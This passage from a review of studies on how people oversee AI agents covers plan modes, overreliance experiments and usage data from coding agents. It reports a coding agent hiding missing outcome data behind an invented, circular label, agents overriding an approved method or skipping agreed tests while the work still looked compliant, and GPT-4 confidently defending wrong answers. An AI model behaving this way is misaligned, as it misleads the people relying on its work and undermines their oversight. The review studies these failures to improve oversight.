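- People in the "what if" group (50) named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
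- People in the combined group (59) answered both kinds of question.
- People in the control group (60) clicked a button to proceed.

Everyone then gave a final rating and wrote feedback on the AI's work. The researchers counted a response as overreliance if the written feedback accepted a faulty plan or draft. This is a better measure than asking about trust, because participants had to find the fault themselves.

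#### Assumptions against "what if"

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the "what if" group. The difference was statistically significant, with an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. For two groups of this size, that is a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. The assumptions group also judged the plans more accurately than the "what if" group, with a smaller effect of 0.12. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that asking about assumptions reduces overreliance without adding to mental load. Their workload scores support the claim about mental load, since overall load did not differ significantly between the four groups.

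The first part goes beyond the evidence, because the assumptions group did not differ significantly from the control group in overreliance. The experiment shows that one kind of question worked better than another, and the "what if" questions may have done some harm. The test also treats each person's three answers about flawed plans as if they came from three different people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

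A second analysis, which allows for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the simple comparison. It reports accuracy of 33% in the assumptions group, 52% in the control group and 58% in the "what if" group, which is the opposite order. It also reports that people judged flawed plans more accurately than sound ones, although the raw results show the reverse. Both contradictions would disappear if these percentages were rates of wrong answers, and some of the wording suggests they are. The assumption questions might then have improved accuracy over an ordinary review without questions, but this advantage is unproven because the analysis gives two conflicting tests of the difference (p = 0.002 and p = 0.33).

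Ghosh and colleagues also report that people found the "what if" questions more helpful than the assumption questions, even though they worked less well. The evidence for this is also weak, since the ratings of the two kinds of question did not differ significantly, and in separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumption questions and four preferred "what if". The mismatch between ratings and results was clearer in the combined group, whose members rated their questions as significantly more helpful than the other groups did but did not catch significantly more faults.

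#### How the questions might help

The interviews suggest a reason to investigate further. Five of the 12 people had gone to the draft first, and three others used the plan only for reference. The questions led people to return to steps they had skipped. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing how to begin checking it. When asked about assumptions, they went back to one step of the plan and realised that the AI seemed to have assumed access to information nobody had given it.

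This resembles an active design review, in which reviewers have to find the assumptions behind a design. In the wage example, the step "compare the trainees with men in the national survey" assumes that without the programme, the trainees would have earned about as much as those men. Most analysts who wrote that assumption down would want to check it by comparing what the two groups earned before the programme. They would be much less likely to make that comparison if they were instead asked what would happen if the step failed.

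However, GPT-4o wrote the lists of possible assumptions, so they may omit the same things as an AI-written plan. Questions about the steps in a plan also do little to help people notice a missing step. Ghosh and colleagues did not set out to compare types of fault, so it is unclear whether their questions worked better for some than for others.

Participants had also seen the finished draft before they answered any questions, so the experiment is closer to reviewing a plan alongside its result than to approving it in advance. Seeing the draft first may have made some faults easier to find, or it may have made people more attached to a draft that already looked complete.

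### Professionals on an unfamiliar problem

All three plan experiments used short tasks with answers the researchers knew. The researchers randomly assigned people to different ways of working, so differences between the groups can reveal causes. But the participants were mostly reviewing other people's errands, puzzles and documents, and none had to keep using the chosen method for weeks. An expert reviewing a plan for their own project would know and care more about it, though they might also be more rushed.

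*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) came closer to professional conditions. The researchers watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists use a coding agent on a test that a large software company had given to job applicants. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data did not record who had left, which was stated in the instructions.

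When left to itself, the agent usually hid this gap by inventing a label for the missing outcome and then predicting the label from the same data it had used to create it. For example, it might count people as leavers if they attend few meetings, then use meeting attendance to predict who leaves. The predictions would look excellent, but they would not show whether the model can predict who actually leaves. Of the 15 participants who presented a trained model, 11 submitted one with this fault.

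The bad method here produced an impressive accuracy of around 90% or more, so a person who waited for the result would have had less reason to be suspicious than in the wage analysis, where a wrong comparison group produced an absurd number. "Create a label for employees who left" could also look harmless in a plan. A reviewer would need to ask which data the label came from and whether the model would use those data again.

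People who delegated more to the agent completed more of the task but were also more likely to submit invalid work. Those with more expertise in data science more often divided up the problem and questioned the agent's assumptions, and they completed less. Ma and colleagues did not assign people to these ways of working, so the pattern could be due as much to what experts already knew as to how they used the agent. The time limit also made participants choose between understanding the task and finishing it, whereas the job applicants had several days. Because the study had only 20 participants, it is most useful for suggesting what larger experiments should test.

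It also casts doubt on using questionnaires instead of watching people work. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed, and those who trusted the agent more felt more confident but did not produce better work.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's plan

In each of the plan experiments, the AI wrote the method and people reacted to it. In the stronger form of the split, the person chooses the method first. The order probably matters because of anchoring, the tendency of a first suggestion to pull later judgements towards it. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) explains that making people decide before they see a recommendation is meant to counter this tendency. An analyst who has read a fluent plan built on the national survey may find it hard to think of the randomised control group.

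*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) provides some related evidence. The researchers asked 200 people to write plans for events such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. Participants could request advice from an AI, but the researchers had removed an important step from every piece of advice. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. They had chosen to ask for help and tended to be less confident in their own planning, so some might have missed the step anyway.

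In a second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues randomly chose which of 300 people would see advice. Seeing it made people more confident in both the AI and themselves. That combination is bad for a reviewer, because someone who feels more capable after reading a plan has less reason to look for what it left out.

Neither experiment had a group that wrote a complete plan before seeing the AI's. One of the forcing functions that Buçinca and colleagues tested had people decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, but only for single recommendations. There seems to be no experiment in which people choose a method, see the AI's, and then have an AI carry out the one they settle on.

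Such an experiment could give everyone the same problem and the same agent to implement the solution. One group would approve or edit the AI's plan, as in plan mode. Another would write down a method before seeing the AI's plan, then choose one or combine the two. The AI's plans would need to include both sound ones and ones with serious faults, because people can also become attached to their own weak method and reject a better one. The researchers would have to compare the final results, because a plan that looks better may not produce a better result.

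The people who write their own method first would also spend longer on the problem, so any benefit might come from the extra time. A third group should therefore spend the same time studying the AI's plan. If that group did just as well, a tool could provide the benefit by slowing people down, without requiring them to come up with a method.

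## Experiments with plan modes for programmers and spreadsheet users

In most plan modes, the AI writes the first draft of the method and the user can change it before the AI acts. Two studies from 2026 tested plan modes on more open-ended work than errands and puzzles. In one, programmers planned new features for a real application, and in the other, people built and analysed spreadsheets for their own needs.

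### From request to execution

Suppose the analyst turns on plan mode and asks whether the training programme raised wages. A typical session would go like this:

1. The agent investigates without changing anything. It opens the earnings records and the surveys, and reads any existing code.
2. It asks about points that the files don't settle, such as whether "wages" means hourly pay or yearly earnings.
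3. It writes a plan, which might name the comparison group, the statistical model and the charts.
4. The analyst edits the plan, sends it back with comments, or approves it.
5. The agent carries out the plan, and can now change files.

The order of the first two steps varies. Cursor's *Plan Mode*, the documentation for an AI code editor, puts the questions before the research. An agent can sensibly ask what "wages" means at that point, but it won't know to ask about the high earlier earnings of the men surveyed until it has opened the survey.

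Toolmakers also have to stop the agent from starting work too soon. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that delegates planning to a second agent, whose tools can read files but not change the code. If the work reveals something unexpected, such as a failed test that points to a deeper problem, the main agent can request a revised plan. This keeps the plan up to date, but the user must also see the revision to keep control of the method.

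When users approve a plan in Claude Code, they can also choose how the agent's work is reviewed. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, they can check each edit by hand or switch to "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions instead. This model checks for dangers such as destroyed files or leaked data, and a poor comparison group would not be grounds for blocking an action. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for questions, unless the user's instructions explicitly rely on them. An analyst who chooses auto mode should therefore specify in the plan when the agent must stop and ask.

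Developers who are careful at one checkpoint may not be careful at another. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without looking closely.

### How practitioners read plans

Before building their own planning tool, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans they got from coding agents. Nine worked at large software companies and one was a student. The interviewees often gave small changes straight to an agent but planned more carefully for large features, unfamiliar systems and sensitive components.

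Six of the ten skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them, or just approved them. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line. Another read at most one page and later found that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. High approval rates in company deployments are therefore weak evidence of how carefully anyone read the plans.

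Skimming the plan is a reasonable way to save effort if the developer reads the code afterwards. But one interviewee barely reviewed finished code because they had already seen the plan, and a developer who also skimmed plans would check neither the plan nor the code carefully. Felder and colleagues cite *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), another interview study, for the similar finding that some developers treated the plan as a stand-in for the agent's work and assumed that the agent had followed it.

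Reading plans more closely would not have solved every problem. One interviewee described a plan that depended on a connection the company's network didn't allow. The agent had overlooked the restriction, which was in another team's documentation, and nothing in the plan revealed it.

### A plan designed for selective readers

Felder and colleagues assumed that people would keep reading selectively, and built Waypoint, a code editor extension, to direct their attention to the parts that matter most. The agent has to label each important assumption by what supports it: something it saw in the code, a claim from a named source, a check it will run later, or nothing. It also lists its main decisions with the alternatives it rejected, and gives criteria for judging whether each phase has succeeded. Readers can comment on any passage, edit the text, reject an assumption or decision, and add their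 own criteria.

In the wage example, the agent would have to state what supports the assumption that the surveyed men resemble the trainees. If it had not compared the two groups' earlier earnings, it would have to call the assumption unsupported or add a check. Waypoint also has the agent reread the finished draft for premises it used but did not state, which should catch some omissions.

Waypoint counts an assumption as accepted unless the reader rejects it. Felder and colleagues chose this to avoid a long series of confirmations, which people would probably have clicked through. As a result, an approved plan doesn't show whether the reader thought about an assumption or never read it.

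#### Sixteen developers, two features

Felder and colleagues then compared Waypoint with the native plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. The 16 participants had all done professional software work, although most had five years' experience or less. Each planned two features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager whose code they had never seen. One feature was a trash folder for deleted bookmarks and the other let users arrange bookmarks by hand. They used Waypoint for one feature and a native plan mode for the other, with the same AI model both times, and stopped planning once they were ready to let the agent start.

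Reviewing and revising the plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with the native modes, including the time the agent spent on revisions. The researchers split participants' comments into separate requests and sorted them by subject:

| Subject of the request | Waypoint | Native plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or other evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Clarification | 17 | 11 |
| What the software should do | 15 | 7 |
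| More detail | 8 | 3 |
| Approval of a particular proposal | 8 | 0 |
| Presentation of the plan | 7 | 12 |
| How to build the software | 6 | 7 |
| Steering the agent or session | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 83 | 54 |

With Waypoint, people asked for far more verification, more often corrected or added to what the software should do, and spent less effort on making the plan readable. This shift is useful, but Waypoint had little effect on requests about how to build the software, which are the closest to method choice. People made six of these requests with Waypoint and seven with the native modes, even though Waypoint displayed the agent's decisions and the alternatives. Participants may have judged those decisions to be sound. They also had little basis for challenging decisions about unfamiliar code, and a developer who knew the project might object more often.

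The longer review makes the other differences harder to interpret. Requests rose by 54% while review time more than doubled, so participants might have made some of the extra requests on an ordinary plan if they had spent 18 minutes on it. No format got everyone to take part. In seven of the 32 sessions, the participant made no request or comment on the plan.

#### Readier to approve, but no better on the quiz

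After each session, participants rated their experience on a five-point scale. They felt more in control with Waypoint (4.13 against 3.25) and better able to judge the plan's assumptions (3.81 against 3.13). They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes (3.88 against 3.38). The last difference was small, and because the researchers tested many ratings separately, it could easily be due to chance.

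Participants also took a three-question quiz from memory and rated how well they understood what the plan would change and why. Neither the quiz scores nor the ratings differed significantly between the two conditions. But when the researchers asked participants to choose directly between the tools, 15 of the 16 said Waypoint had given them a better understanding of what the agent would do.

A direct comparison may pick up a real difference that separate ratings miss, or people may have been generous to a new tool that the researchers had just taught them to use. The quiz results don't show which explanation is right, because two of the three questions were about the structure and workings of Karakeep's code and the third was about the participant's own plan. With 16 people and three questions each, the quiz could also have missed a worthwhile gain in understanding.

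### From approved plan to finished code

Felder and colleagues next had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans without human help. For comparison, they ran 16 implementations with no plan. All 48 implementations passed every test of the required features, so the tests could not show any benefit from planning, with or without Waypoint.

They were also rather easy to pass, because they checked the database and server code but not the screens that people would use. One implementation of a native plan passed them all even though the agent had stopped after the server work and left out the planned web and mobile changes. Longer-term records might be more informative. Abubakar and colleagues suggest comparing how often developers in an open-source project later reverse changes made with and without a plan file, controlling for each change's author and size.

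Felder and colleagues checked whether the code followed the participants' own requests. The accepted plans included 51 requests that the researchers could check, such as a feature, a test or a way of building the software. The agents followed 31 of the 33 in the Waypoint plans and 11 of the 18 in the native plans.

One of the broken commitments was a clear choice of method. The trash feature keeps deleted bookmarks in the database and marks them with a deletion date. Every part of the program that fetches bookmarks must then exclude the marked ones, or they will reappear. A participant using native plan mode saw that this would mean changing 83 places in the code one by one, and asked the agent to restructure the program instead. The accepted plan introduced a shared module for fetching bookmarks, so that the rule for excluding deleted ones would be in one place.

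The agent created the module but connected only one of those places to it. It then added the rule to the others separately, across 34 files, which was the approach the participant had rejected. The finished program passed all 15 tests. But a programmer who later writes new code to fetch bookmarks may have to remember the rule, and if they forget, deleted bookmarks could reappear.

Liu and colleagues had already found that agents often depart from plans. In this case, the person chose the method and the plan recorded it, but the agent overrode that choice during implementation. The departure would have been unusually easy to miss because the feature worked and the module existed under the name given in the plan. A developer who checked the list of new files against the plan would probably have concluded that the agent had followed it.

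#### Why Waypoint's commitments fared better

Agents kept 31 of 33 Waypoint commitments and 11 of 18 native ones, and most of the gap came from checks they had agreed to and then skipped. Six of the seven broken native commitments concerned tests, final verification or delivering the work in small increments. The seventh, the shared module, concerned the software itself, as did both of Waypoint's broken commitments. In one of Waypoint's, the agent left out the button or screen for restoring deleted bookmarks.

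Waypoint also tells the agent to run the agreed checks during implementation and to record evidence for each. That instruction may explain the better record more than anything the participants did while reviewing. Felder and colleagues compared two complete workflows, so they can't separate the effects of the layout, the longer review and the instructions to the implementing agent. If the instructions caused most of the improvement, a team could get much of the benefit by requiring evidence for each check, even if nobody read the plan more carefully.

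The agents added an average of 7.6 test cases with Waypoint and 3.3 with the native modes. Implementation also took longer with Waypoint, 21.7 minutes against 15.0, and cost $4.15 instead of $3.29. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, practitioners who work from written specifications report a similar trade-off, with more reliable agents but more effort spent on planning and review. The extra $0.86 and seven minutes of computer time would matter little for an important feature. The additional ten minutes or so of a developer's attention matters more, especially for someone who reviews several plans a day.

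### Planning a spreadsheet

Spreadsheet users often discover what they want by building something and looking at it, so they may have less reason to plan than programmers do. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype plan mode for Microsoft Excel with 24 regular spreadsheet users. The researchers work at Microsoft, which has since added the feature to Excel.

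The prototype reads the workbook and asks questions if the request is ambiguous. If the user ignores a question, the prototype makes an assumption and states it in the plan. The plan has at most seven one-sentence steps, which the user can edit, reorder or carry out in part before deciding whether to continue. The researchers built separate agents for planning and editing because a single agent with both sets of instructions sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while still planning.

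Half of the participants created a personal budget and a personal schedule. The other half analysed existing data to plan a holiday and pick a film to watch. Each person used plan mode for one task and an ordinary agent, which started editing at once, for the other. The researchers counted the requirements that people expressed, such as an expense category or a limit on hotel prices, and noted what had prompted them:

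| Average requirements per person | Plan mode | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| In answer to the agent's questions | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| After seeing the plan | 0.7 | – |
| After seeing changes to the workbook | 1.3 | 3.1 |

In plan mode, people expressed 14% of their requirements after the agent had started editing, compared with 41% for the ordinary agent. Most of this change came from the agent's questions. Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions, but only ten of the 24 participants changed the first plan, and only two edited its text directly. A tool that asked the same questions and then started work without showing a plan might have got much the same result, but the study did not include such a tool.

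People stated almost the same number of distinct requirements with plan mode (6.5) as without it (6.4). With plan mode, they mostly said the same things earlier and in more detail. They also spent 1.6 minutes longer on each task, even though they needed fewer rounds of refinement. The AI produced about a third less text, counting its reasoning and its edits. Plan mode therefore reduced the AI's work but slightly increased the user's, which qualifies the claim by advocates of planning that it saves effort.

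#### Similar workbooks

The finished workbooks had much the same content with and without plan mode. For the two creation tasks, the researchers counted features such as expense categories, savings goals and task priorities. The median budget had 9 features with plan mode and 10.5 without it, and the median schedule had 3 with it and 4.5 without. For the analysis tasks, they counted the columns of data that people used to filter or sort the options. The median was 4.5 with plan mode and 5 without it. Budgets made without plan mode had more separate tables, a median of 10.5 compared with 4.5, but the extra tables added little new content.

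Counting features shows what a workbook contains, but not whether its formulas are correct or whether the holiday was a good choice. A personal budget also has no single right answer, so plan mode rarely had a clearly wrong method to prevent. The study is therefore better evidence about how people express preferences than about how errors compound. In the wage example, it is more relevant to a question such as "hourly pay or yearly earnings?" than to the choice of comparison group.

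When Kumar and colleagues asked 24 people to compare plan mode with the ordinary agent, most preferred plan mode on almost every question about creativity and collaboration. When rating each spreadsheet separately, however, 22 were very satisfied with the one from plan mode and 23 with the one from the ordinary agent. People creating a budget or schedule strongly preferred plan mode, but those analysing data were more ambivalent and on some questions leaned towards the ordinary agent. Seven participants liked being able to refine the result quickly without a plan. "You can just change your mind on the fly," one said. Data analysts who learn about their data by trying things may well feel the same.

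#### Control that people don't use

Kumar and colleagues suggest two reasons why the workbooks were so similar. The agent may have asked about things that users would have mentioned later anyway, or that the ordinary agent would have included by default. The agent's choices about what to prioritize may also have shaped the workbooks in both conditions, because users answered its questions and mostly left its plan alone. The researchers call this second possibility automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestions too readily. They recommend questions that make users reflect on their assumptions, not only ones that collect preferences.

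The researchers propose that people still liked plan mode because control is valuable even to those who don't use it. Fourteen participants praised the ability to edit or rearrange the steps, although only two edited the plan directly. Kazemitabaar and colleagues had found the same contrast among data analysts, who felt more in control but didn't complete more tasks.

This is a fair account of what makes a tool pleasant to use, since people may value being able to edit a plan even if they never do. But being able to edit a plan protects them only if they would notice when it needs editing, and neither the praise nor the unused editing features show whether these users would have noticed a bad plan.

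### Confidence and deference

In both studies, planning tools changed how people communicated with the agent. Spreadsheet users stated more of their requirements before the work began, and programmers using Waypoint paid more attention to behaviour and verification. Neither study found a clear improvement in the finished product on its main measures, although Waypoint's agents kept more of their commitments and wrote more tests. Waypoint's users also became more willing to authorise the plan, but they did not score significantly better on the quiz.

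Their extra willingness could be deference. A plan with labelled assumptions, rejected alternatives and criteria for success looks thoroughly examined, so a reader may trust it without examining it themselves. He et al. found that people trusted sound and flawed plans equally often. If a better layout made both kinds more convincing, people would approve more flawed plans while feeling more in control.

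The willingness could also have been justified, since participants rated Waypoint's plans as more complete and the agents that carried them out left fewer commitments unmet. The researchers can't distinguish the two explanations because they did not plant faults in any of the plans. They could test this by giving half of the participants a plan with a false assumption and checking whether Waypoint made people more doubtful about the flawed plans or readier to approve all plans.

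A more thorough test of understanding would help too. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a web game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. They then asked each student 12 questions about their own code. Agent users finished more of the game but did much worse on the questions, even though they could accept or reject every edit and the agent summarised its work. Students still preferred using agents, which were quick and easy. The study shows that people can have the chance to review changes and still poorly understand what they approved, and that their preferences are a poor guide to how much they understand, although it did not test plan mode.

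Felder and colleagues reply that a person can approve a plan responsibly without understanding the whole codebase. The person should be able to judge the plan's scope, assumptions and evidence, and should have to approve it again if these change. They call this "justified delegation" and distinguish it from general trust in the agent. The standard is sensible, since people approve architects' and surgeons' plans without being able to do the work themselves. It also makes the quiz less damaging, because most of the quiz concerned the codebase.

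The standard is still hard to meet. Participants said Waypoint made them better at judging assumptions, but nobody tested whether it did. A reviewer also has to know enough to notice when the list leaves out an important assumption, as it did with the interviewee's network restriction.

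## Who decides what in real use

In the experiments on plan modes, researchers decided when people would see a plan, but at work people choose how much of the thinking to hand over to the AI. Records of those choices are weaker evidence of cause and effect than experiments are, but they show what people do with their own projects.

The largest of these records is Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code, which covers about 400,000 sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The study used a language model to list the meaningful decisions in each transcript, classify them as planning or execution, and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions set the goal, the approach and the standard for finished work, while execution decisions cover details such as files, code and commands. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but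 only 20% of the execution decisions.

Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. But a 70% share of planning decisions doesn't establish who chooses the method, because planning here includes the goal and the definition of success as well as the approach. Suppose a session on the wage question contains ten planning decisions. The analyst makes seven, including which earnings, people and years to study and what the memo must cover. Claude makes the other three, choosing the comparison group, the exclusion rule and the statistical model. The analyst scores 70% even though Claude has chosen the entire method. An analyst who chose the whole method and left Claude to settle three points about the memo would also score 70%.

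Approved proposals are also hard to attribute. If Claude suggests the national survey and the analyst types "go ahead", the classifier has to attribute the choice to one of them, though the transcript doesn't show whether the analyst thought about it. The 70% could be considerably higher or lower depending on the rule for such cases.

### How far the agent runs on one instruction

A typical session has about four prompts from the user, and each sets off a chain of actions such as reading a file or running a command. Anthropic compared the length of these chains:

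| Type of session | Claude's actions per prompt |
|---|---|
| All sessions, on average | about 10 |
| User makes over 80% of the execution decisions | about 8 |
| Claude makes over 80% of the planning decisions | about 16 |
| User rated a novice at the task | about 5 |
| User rated an expert at the task | about 12 |

Claude did the most between prompts when it also did the planning, as one would expect if nobody else was steering. But experts also set off much longer chains of actions than novices did. An expert can probably give an instruction precise enough for the agent to work on for a long time, whereas when someone leaves the planning to Claude, the chain is long because Claude fills in whatever the instruction left out. A manager who sees an agent running for an hour therefore can't tell from the length of the run whether a person chose the method.

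In about 2% of sessions, Claude averaged more than 100 actions per prompt, according to Anthropic's notes to the study. An agent has plenty of time to drift from its instructions in a run that long.

### Expertise and success

The same kind of classifier rated each user's expertise at the particular task. An accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if they told Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and caught the case it got wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner.

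Anthropic's strictest measure, verified success, requires the model to judge that users achieved what they set out to do, and also requires at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests or code saved to the project. The rates below compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month:

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
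| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. Working in software made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. These figures suggest that a person who understands the problem can direct an agent without being a leading expert or being able to write the code.

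However, expertise was not randomly assigned, and some of its link with success could come from how Anthropic measured them. The model judged both from the same transcript. It judged expertise partly by what the user asked Claude to verify, so a user who asks for tests looks more expert, and the tests, if they pass, also count as evidence of success. It also considered whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that goes wrong may make its user look like a novice.

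The success measure can also miss a bad choice of method. Suppose the analyst accepts the survey comparison, Claude writes correct code for it, the tests pass, and the analyst thanks Claude and saves the work. The session would probably count as a verified success, even though the estimate is wrong by more than ten thousand dollars. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see what happened to the work afterwards. It used automatic logs to check some labels and found that more than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code did contain code changes, but such logs don't show whose idea a change was.

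Anthropic's main comparisons group success by expertise rather than by who made the planning decisions, so they don't test how dividing those decisions affects success. They also leave out automated runs, in which a program prompts Claude and no person takes part, though Anthropic says these make up a substantial share of activity. Including them would probably have lowered the person's share of planning.

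### Consultants who kept both decisions

The consultants study provides more evidence about results, because its researchers grouped participants by who made the decisions and scored their answers against a correct one. Walsh's *3 ways to use AI* reports that 244 junior associates and consultants at Boston Consulting Group had to recommend which of a fictional company's three brands should receive investment. They used interview notes, business data and a tool built on GPT-4 to write a memo to the chief executive. The researchers scored each memo on whether it picked the right brand and how persuasive it was.

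| Group | Share of consultants | Who decided | Accuracy | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaurs | 14% | The person decided both what and how | Highest | High |
| Cyborgs | 60% | The person decided what, the AI much of how | Lower | High |
| Self-automators | 27% | The AI decided both | Lower | Lower |

No consultant let the AI decide what to do while deciding for themselves how to do it. Consultants who made both decisions outperformed those who decided only what to do, which suggests that people lose something important when they set the goal and leave the method to the AI.

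The cyborgs broke the problem into parts, challenged the AI's answers and pointed out contradictions. Some asked the AI to check its own work, and Candelon and colleagues report that its confident defence of a wrong answer sometimes convinced them. The self-automators put in much less effort. They typically pasted all the data into one prompt, and 44% of them submitted the result unchanged, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. The researchers suspect that self-automation is more common in ordinary offices, because these consultants were highly motivated and knew they were being watched.

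The study's scheme counts both choosing a method and implementing it as "how". The centaurs looked up formulas and then did the calculations themselves, so either choosing the method or doing the calculations could have protected them from the AI's mistakes. The students in the space-capsule experiment kept their manual skills when the aid recommended actions but left them to carry those out, which is a reason to take seriously the possibility that doing the calculations protected the centaurs. None of the three groups describes people who choose the method and have the AI do everything else.

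Candelon and colleagues report the ranking but not the rates of correct answers. Only about 34 people were centaurs, so their success rate would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

#### Did the method of working cause the result?

Every consultant had the same task and tools, and nobody told them how to work with the AI. Those who already knew how to analyse the brands may have had less need to ask the AI for an analysis and been more likely to get the answer right. If so, telling a self-automator to work like a centaur might slow them down without correcting their answer.

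*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment at the same firm. On a business problem beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants with the AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than consultants without it. Fortune (2023) puts the loss at about 23%. If that is the relative drop for the same comparison, about 83% of the consultants without AI were right and about 64% of those with it. Interviews suggested that GPT-4 could justify almost any recommendation and that people relied on its conclusions instead of examining the reasoning.

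The later study seems to have used the same problem or a very similar one. The centaurs may have done best simply because they let the AI influence them least, and its influence did harm on this problem. On a problem the AI usually gets right, the self-automators might do best. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model might well pick the right brand.

*AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of assessing whether quantitative social science research is reproducible. People assisted by AI did better than AI-led teams, but no better than people working without AI. The study compared whole ways of working, so it can't isolate the effect of the choice of method, but finding a similar ranking in another profession makes the consultants' result seem less peculiar to one task.

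### How developers say they divide the work

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) begins with the writings of four prominent programmers who had adopted coding agents early. In 2025 all four let their agents draft specifications or suggest alternatives, but made the decisions about architecture and technology themselves.

The researchers then asked a wider group of developers, in August and September 2026, who should do each of 19 tasks. These are some of the answers from the 171 people who regularly used coding agents:

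| Task | Mainly or only the person | About equally | Mainly or only the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging that a change is ready to release | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Deciding what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Defining what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Developing and criticising ideas in a plan | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| Judging which information matters | 46% | 26% | 28% |
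| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Splitting work into pieces a person can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Implementing a change and checking it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Building throwaway prototypes of different approaches | 4% | 12% | 84% |

Developers largely agree on who should handle the goal and the code, but disagree about the steps in between. Planning is the item closest to choosing a method, and just over half would keep it mainly for people. In 2025, the four early adopters decided for themselves which information mattered and how to split up the work, but the developers in 2026 leaned towards sharing both tasks with the agent. Ververs and colleagues attribute these changes to agents becoming better at managing information and planning.

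The answers on review give weaker support to the idea that people stay in charge. Nearly nine in ten developers want a person to judge whether a change is ready, but only about a third want a person to do most of the checking for problems. Someone who approves a release because the agent found nothing wrong still makes the final decision, but leaves most of the judging to the agent.

The prototypes are more encouraging because an agent can build rough versions of several approaches in the time a programmer once needed for one, and the programmer can see them work before choosing. An analyst could similarly run trial estimates before choosing a comparison group.

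These are opinions about who should do the work, and developers may behave differently when they are busy. Ververs and colleagues treat the percentages as rough because they recruited through their own networks and LinkedIn groups, and almost two thirds of the respondents who named a country worked in Germany.

#### When they want to be involved

The survey also described two styles of working. In one, the developer and agent divide the work cleanly, and the developer inspects what the agent hands over. In the other, they work through the task together, which takes continuous attention but helps the developer understand the result better. Among agent users, 34% leaned towards working together on a familiar task whose result is easy to check, compared with 78% on an unfamiliar task with subtle requirements, where mistakes would not be obvious.

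That is a sensible way to ration attention, but it depends on the developer recognising which tasks are subtle. The wage question looks like a routine comparison of averages to anyone who has never seen such a comparison go wrong.

In their written answers, many developers described a sequence close to this split. They reach a shared understanding with the agent, let it implement the change alone, then review the result. Others questioned the agent about a prototype until they understood it. One wanted the agent to work without supervision but bring its evidence, assumptions and a few important decisions to agreed checkpoints. Another found reviewing so dull that, they wrote, "I just sign a contract where the machine says it works".

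### A research team that split its own work

Ververs and colleagues split the work carefully when they used a coding agent to analyse those written answers. The task was to label passages in 154 answers by the ideas they expressed. Prechelt labelled about a third of the answers by hand before handing the rest to the agent. By then the main groups of labels and the written rules for using them were in place, so a person who had spent time with the data had already settled the method.

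Claude Opus 5 then applied the labels to all the answers and suggested changes to them in documents of 300 to 700 lines. The researcher accepted, rejected or rewrote the suggestions one by one. Each document took one to three hours, and the project needed eight rounds. The researchers call the process exhausting, but several times faster than labelling by hand.

They did not check how the agent applied each label. It sometimes marked too much or too little of a passage, and sometimes added labels that didn't fit. While writing the article, they noticed that the agent had used the labels for personal preferences too often, so they tightened the definitions and ran another round. They accept the remaining errors because they wanted to discover what views developers hold, not to count those views, and they say the same labels would not have been good enough for counting. How much of the implementation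 they could leave unchecked depended on the purpose of the analysis. An analyst who needs one accurate number for the effect on wages can tolerate far fewer such errors.

### A boundary that moves

People also change how much they hand over as the models improve. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of its staff using Claude Code. Between February and August 2025, the share of transcripts that involved designing or planning code rose from 1.0% to 9.9%. The average number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, and the longest run of actions without human input roughly doubled, to about 21.

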